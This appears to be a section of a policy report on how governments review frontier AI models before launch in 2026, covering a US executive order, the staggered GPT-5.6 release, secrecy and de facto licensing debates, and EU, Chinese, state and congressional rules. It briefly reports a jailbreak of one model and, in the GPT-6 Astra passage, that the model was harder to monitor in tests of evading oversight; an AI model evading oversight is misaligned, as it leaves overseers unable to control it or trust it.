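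More testing before launch would have addressed only some of these problems. Another month might have revealed Amazon's jailbreak, and Anthropic could then have blocked it without taking anything away from customers. But the company still would not have known which further discoveries would be serious enough for a recall. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States also lacks proportionate remedies for the problems it does find. In June officials could have asked for a tighter filter on one kind of request while the rest of the service continued, but they had no established procedure for this.

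The episode gave other developers a reason to involve the government earlier, whether or not they expected the tests to reassure anyone. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process.

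## The United States review process of 2026

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned at the July hearing comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The order was the federal government's second attempt to learn about frontier models before the public could use them, after a reporting requirement in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

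### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the training to the Commerce Department, explain how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of its own safety tests. Probably no model then on sale had used that much computation, so the requirement mainly applied to future models.

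Once a company had reported, it could launch whenever it liked. The government received test results but not the model itself, and had no power to object. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules for quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished them when Trump returned to office.

Trump revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025. His administration called the requirement overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) dates the repeal to three days into the term, which is when Trump signed a second order telling agencies to remove obstacles to AI. After the repeal, officials saw unreleased models mainly when developers chose to show them, as under CAISI's agreements.

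### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The text of the new order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold.
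2. The NSA's director decides where the threshold lies and which models pass it. Those are the "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

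Developers can decline to take part in any part of the process. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a small formal role. Its standards institute advises on the design of the process, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about designations. In practice, CAISI continued to test models, and the Commerce Secretary was one of the main negotiators with developers.

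The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's double role of setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but they work under Defense Department contracts, so they are more independent of the companies than of the government. The article also recommends publishing criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none.

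The clause on licensing provides only that nothing in Section 3 authorises a licensing requirement. Section 5 adds that the order does not impair any power an agency already has by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls to force Fable 5 offline ten days later without breaching the order's text. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable right against the government, so a developer who believed officials had imposed a de facto licence could not sue under the order to stop them.

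### What the thirty days come before

The order allows government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), published by the law firm Latham & Watkins the day after the signing, points out that under this wording the window closes before the limited preview, not before the public launch.

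Many reports count the 30 days differently. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) counts them back from public release. The White House may have contributed to the confusion, because its fact sheet, according to 高, gives both the government and the trusted partners up to 30 days of access before the public launch.

The difference affects how long customers wait. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March, gives the government the full 30 days and then runs a two-week preview. Under the order's text, partners get the model on 31 March and the public gets it on 14 April. If the 30 days had to precede only the public launch, the preview could run during the government's review and the public could have the model on 31 March.

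Thirty days is also a maximum; a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The order sets no length for the preview, so even a developer that follows it exactly can't calculate a launch date. It also doesn't specify what happens if a developer wants to skip the preview and release directly to the public.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump was due to sign it at a ceremony on 21 May, but the White House postponed the event over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Axios reported weeks of infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. Industry lobbying reportedly also played a part.

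A 90-day review would have been very long by the industry's standards. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight weeks later. If each had received a 90-day review, the government would have had to start reviewing the second model before it finished the first. But the shorter window gives testers less time, and lack of time already limits what they can find.

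### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after Trump signed the order but before the agencies finished designing the process. Axios reported that the company began showing the model to officials about a month before its release, and that Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that these talks began before the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, so OpenAI did not start them in response to that.

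OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. It knew it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected officials to limit the first customers to about 20 and approve each of them. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Its source said the government did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

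OpenAI's results partly support that description. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the company found Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. When asked to attack the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working one. OpenAI's published rules therefore allowed it to sell the model with strong safeguards, but officials wanted more caution than those rules required.

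The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI gave access through its API and its coding tool, Codex, but did not disclose who the customers were or what kinds of organisations they came from, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the participants with the government, without specifying who had chosen them. Altman was blunter with staff, telling them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and received feedback. These accounts are compatible with the word "shared", but they suggest that officials could keep a customer out.

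When OpenAI announced the preview, it wrote that government control over access shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The company called its cooperation a short-term step and the surest way to a wide release within weeks. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

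CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and that night the company announced a Thursday launch. Axios' *Scoop* also reports that a White House official denied there was any green light to give. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day preview.

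Altman praised the process in a CNBC interview that day. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (Quartz, 2026), in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them. Axios reported that he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next model's review to go more smoothly.

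His praise is consistent with his earlier complaint, because he had objected to officials choosing customers, not to testing. He also had reason to be polite, since OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. He confirmed those talks in the same interview but disputed reports that OpenAI had offered 5 per cent. The process he praised didn't meet the first of his own three conditions, because there were no written rules yet for anyone to understand.

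In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Smillie (2026) notes that Altman did not describe any of the "many changes" he said OpenAI made during the talks. They could have been fixes to the safeguards, adjustments to the list of customers or improvements that OpenAI would have made anyway. Without knowing which, outsiders can't judge whether the 13-day delay made the model safer. The government, which shares OpenAI's interest in showing that the delay was useful, hasn't described the changes either.

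### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework the order called for "was complete by the deadline". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The next day staff from more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the framework. It may not have been quite finished, since 高 reports that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

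The White House decided not to publish the framework. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies will get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The public's information comes from the order and from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models above a classified cyber threshold |
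| Are open-weight models included? | Not for now, according to several anonymous sources |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days under the order |
| Who are the trusted partners? | No public list or criteria |
| Can a foreign government be one? | Unclear; the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond |
| Who runs it? | Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick jointly; the White House had named no single office by August |

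The Next Web reported that the official explained the secrecy by saying the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified. The order doesn't require publication, so the White House is allowed to keep the framework private, but the lack of a requirement isn't a reason to do so.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the benchmark than for the review procedure. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the United States most. These concerns hardly apply to procedural details such as how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. By leaving the framework unclassified, the White House has more or less conceded that publishing it would not damage national security.

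Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions. Semafor reported that the White House had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. The organisations argue that the largest developers can plan around rules that their competitors can't read. A small company is unlikely to have a covered model this year, but if it hopes to build one, it needs to know what the government will want from it, ideally before it raises the money.

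Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards the administration was using. Neither letter led to prompt publication. The text was still unavailable when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September and when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

The exemption for open weights is the most surprising leaked detail. Three people familiar with the policy described it to the reporters of *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Open models did not yet match the best closed American ones, so exempting them may have done little harm at first. There was also pressure to favour open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of them, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting.

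The exemption for open models affects only those good enough at hacking to pass the cyber threshold, since weaker models would not be covered anyway. Those are the models for which a review before release would be most valuable, because nobody can recall published weights. The government could ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for 13 days and then, if necessary, to switch it off. With a comparable open model, it could object only before release, and under this policy it has chosen not to review the model then. A practical defence of the policy is that Chinese developers publish many of the leading open models and would probably not submit them to the NSA. That defence doesn't apply to American developers of open models, whom the government could ask to submit theirs.

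### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the White House completed the framework. It was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had slowed the release in August to add safety tests.

Astra was nevertheless released on a faster schedule than GPT-5.6. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

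Fried mentions no US government review of Astra, but there may have been one. The August delay gave agencies time to examine the model, and later in September a White House official told Politico that US agencies had first access to every new frontier model. The quick release is consistent with Altman's prediction that the next review would go more smoothly, but also with the government having played no part. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't work out whether Astra counted as a covered frontier model. They also can't tell from an organisation's membership of Daybreak Access whether it was a trusted partner under the order or just a customer that OpenAI had picked.

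OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. This concern falls outside the order, whose benchmark doesn't measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's evaluations of how well people can monitor the model and of the model's alignment.

### Whether this is licensing in practice

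Some lawyers expected the voluntary process to gradually become less voluntary. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The law firm Taft thought that taking part might become an industry norm and influence what the government buys. Critics of the administration think the change happened within the month.

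In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, makes the most detailed case that the administration's steps together work as a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step created one. He argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets them early and determines when companies may release them to the public. The order is voluntary, but ten days after it was signed the government forced Anthropic's models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that every later developer will do the same.

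Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, reached a similar conclusion from the right. He told his readers that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, develops his main concern, the lack of rules. It argues that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the administration, which did not seem to know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

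The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios in July, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". By this account, the tests and meetings were voluntary, and OpenAI could have refused the request it followed.

A comparison with ordinary licensing helps to separate what the two sides disagree about from what they don't.

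| | Licensing under a statute | US practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer apply? | Yes | No, but officials may ask it to wait |
| What standard applies? | Usually a published one | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| What if it launches anyway? | A penalty set by law | No penalty under the order; possible use of other powers, such as export controls |
| Is there a formal refusal? | Yes, usually with reasons | No |
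| Can it appeal? | Usually, and then go to court | The order provides no appeal |

The White House is right that no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, and no official could have fined it under Executive Order 14409 for launching on 26 June. Its critics mostly accept this, but they disagree with it about what a sensible company would expect to happen next, and the evidence supports them. Anthropic had just lost its most important product for more than two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also cites a source's claim that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. If that is accurate, the government did more than make a "request".

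Conner's account of OpenAI's motives is less certain. OpenAI was briefing officials before Anthropic's models went offline, and it had its own reasons to cooperate, including the talks about a government stake and a wish to help design the permanent process. It may have accepted the 13-day delay out of fear, or because it valued good relations with the government more than two weeks of sales. The early briefings show that OpenAI wanted to talk, but they don't explain why it let officials vet its customers, which it had neither planned nor wanted.

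Because it lacks the features shown as missing in the table, this system is also worse for developers than a formal licence in some respects. A company that is refused a licence normally receives reasons and can challenge the decision. OpenAI received a request, so it had no decision to appeal. This is presumably why Ball, who is not enthusiastic about regulation, complains as much about the absence of rules as about the government's power.

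Conner thinks an administration may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a president doing it alone and in secret, which would make it easy to favour friends and punish critics. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

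## Laws and bills that set what must precede a launch

Taking part in the process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties that the European Union, China and California impose, and those that New York will impose from January 2027. Of the four, only China makes a company wait for officials before it opens a chatbot to the public. The other three mainly require documents, most of them by launch day. Several proposals in Congress would also let a cabinet secretary or a judge, depending on the proposal, stop a dangerous model.

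| Law or proposal | Who must act | What they must supply | By when | Who can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | A notification, then a safety report | Notification within two weeks of foreseeing or reaching the threshold; report by launch | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
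| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion | A security assessment and a filing | Before public launch | The internet regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on the model; a safety framework from large companies | Report before or at deployment | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of similar models | Much the same as in California | Before or at deployment | Nobody |
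| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report; audits and outside assessments for the biggest companies | Report before or at deployment | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order |
| Senate draft | AI companies | Proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm | When the Commerce Secretary asks | The federal government, with a role for the courts |
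| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Access for outside evaluators | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |

### The European Union

The AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after they reach that threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*.

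A training run that uses 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days passes the EU threshold on day 10, so the developer must notify officials by day 24 at the latest. The notification will usually be due sooner, because a company that has reserved the computers for such a run knows in advance how large it will be. Officials can therefore learn that a model exists months before its launch, but they can't learn much about what it does because the developer hasn't finished training it.

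In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, so Meta has to show compliance another way. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a report that describes the model, gives the results of its safety tests and any outside evaluations, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must give this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. A signatory that needs more time can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

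Officials hear about a model long before anyone can evaluate it, but they receive the evaluation report on roughly the day the model becomes public. The Act sets no waiting period in which they could read the report before the launch.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market got two more years (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest Wave of Obligations Under the EU AI Act Take Effect*, 2025). The Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of August 2026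 would be almost $2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission can also request access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In practice this will mostly work as a recall power, because to block a launch officials would have to identify a serious problem before the safety report arrived. The Commission has said it will continue to use "technical compliance dialogues" first and its formal powers only if those fail. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose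 models by 2030.

A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, changed less for frontier developers than its publicity suggested. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products until August 2028. As Lawfare notes, the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. After the scandal over Grok, the amendment also added the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the ban applies from 2 December 2026. Unlike the duties to notify and report, it forbids developers to launch such systems.

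### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, a month after the government issued them (China Daily). They apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", which in practice include most public chatbots. A company must complete a security assessment and file its service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), through its local office.

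A technical standard from 2024 specifies what the assessment should cover. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions across 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and commercial violations. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that avoids every political subject.

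American testers check whether a model can break into a computer network, while Chinese reviewers mostly check what it will say. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, argues that both governments nevertheless want to see powerful models early in case enforcement after release comes too late. He warns that an American review without statutory limits, deadlines and rights of appeal could gradually become a form of licensing.

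Baidu's Ernie Bot is the best-known chatbot whose public launch waited for regulatory approval. Baidu unveiled it on 16 March 2023 with a recorded demonstration, then offered access by invitation. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would have required a security assessment before a public launch. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval, and several rivals opened their own chatbots the same day.

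Baidu's wait lasted 168 days, but the Interim Measures were in force for only the last 16. For most of that time, the company was waiting for rules it could see coming and for a regulator whose goodwill it needed. It may also have needed time to work on the product, since the recorded demonstration had disappointed investors. Approval came about two weeks after the rules took effect, although officials had presumably been examining the chatbot for much longer.

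The number of filed services has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| February 2026 | 796 |
| June 2026 | 988 |

The first two figures come from Cui (2025), the third from CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), the fourth from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and the last from AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* also counts 598 apps that need only a simpler registration because they use a model someone else has filed. The regulator accepted about 20 filings a month in 2024 and about 48 a month between February and June 2026, so it seems able to handle a growing number. The totals don't show how long an application takes or how many companies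 gave up.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content, and that app stores must check compliance before listing an app. This gives the regulator a way to block a launch without going to court.

China's filing rules largely do not cover open-weight releases. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering such a service, so publishing weights does not appear to require a filing, but running a public chatbot on them does. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, has filed its service, according to CGTN. AppInChina says a company that deploys a model independently must make its own filing, even if it did not train the model. China therefore controls hosted products, which officials could shut down after launch,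 more tightly than weight releases, which cannot be undone. This approach makes sense if the main worry is what Chinese users will read, but it gives little protection against someone abroad using a model to attack a power grid.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must state what the model is for, what restrictions apply to its use and how to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must add to the report a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

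California's law doesn't require good test results, so a developer could publish an alarming report and launch the model immediately afterward. The state can act only if the company fails to publish, makes false statements or breaks its own framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic was taking in that much about every eight minutes in August 2026. The embarrassment of breaking the law probably matters more than the fine to a company of that size.

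SB 53 settles one argument over the voluntary commitments, about when a model counts as deployed. Under the law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Labeling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would therefore not postpone the required report. A limited preview probably also counts as deployment if customers are using the model for their own work.

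In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) presents the law as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's, because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The law suits this modest aim, since some of the evidence it requires would otherwise stay inside the company. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and all developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

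The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended law is still stricter than SB 53 in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, SB 315. None of the three states reviews a model before its launch.

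### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties resemble California's, but it adds outside checks and a power to stop a model.

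The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report before or when deploying it. A company that has also spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, and has revenue above $50 million, needs a public safety framework and an annual audit. A company that reaches $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

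Developers would not have to wait for the verification organisation's approval. But if the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

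The definition of "substantial modification" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes releasing a model's weights if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had already reported on a hosted model would then have to publish a second report before letting people download it. Neither the EU's two-week notification nor China's filing specifically addresses this step.

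Defying an emergency order could cost a company $10 million a day. That is a small part of the largest developers' daily revenue, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act has cleared committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

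### The Senate talks

Senators Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a different kind of bill, built on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking those steps. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Federal courts would have a role in enforcing it (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

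A duty of care requires more of a developer than a duty to publish. A company that honestly describes inadequate precautions complies with SB 53 but could still breach a duty of care. But "reasonable" care is a vague standard, and a developer might not find out what it required until after the launch.

The talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only in the session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In 2025 they had proposed banning the deployment of an advanced system unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme.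 The proposal would have made testing compulsory without requiring a particular result.

Any of these bills would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto will push the next Congress towards light regulation. His prediction seems sound whether or not one shares his preference for light regulation.

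### Anthropic's draft

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, Quartz (2026) reported. The company also wanted officials to have authority to stop or postpone a launch that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 the day before. Two days later the Commerce Department forced it offline.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which included a much narrower power to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show that a risk was both foreseeable and imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack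 or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft closely with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

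In practice, the two bills differ in whether the model stays available during a dispute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend it first and justify the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the government wins.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened imminent mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Weaker public models could produce the same results, so the department would probably have lost, and customers would have kept the model throughout. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 on a preliminary finding for up to 45 days, longer than it was actually offline. Anthropic's main defence might also have been weaker, because the bill excludes public information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if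 it is also available from a source other than an AI model.

Even so, Anthropic would have been better off under the FRONTIER Act than it was in June. It would have received written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date for the order. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

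Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. That is the most likely explanation for the change since June, and an understandable motive, because the government had just shown how it might use a broad power. It explains the rules on state law less well. In its June proposal, Anthropic (2026) wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of state authority. Like the FRONTIER Act, the October draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

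Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the text was a translation of the company's earlier ideas, shared with a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that automate AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. No member of Congress has introduced the draft.

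### Products that reached Europe late

Companies often blame European regulation for late launches. Three cases come up most often.

| Product | United States | European Union | Gap | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Almost 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | GDPR |
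| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

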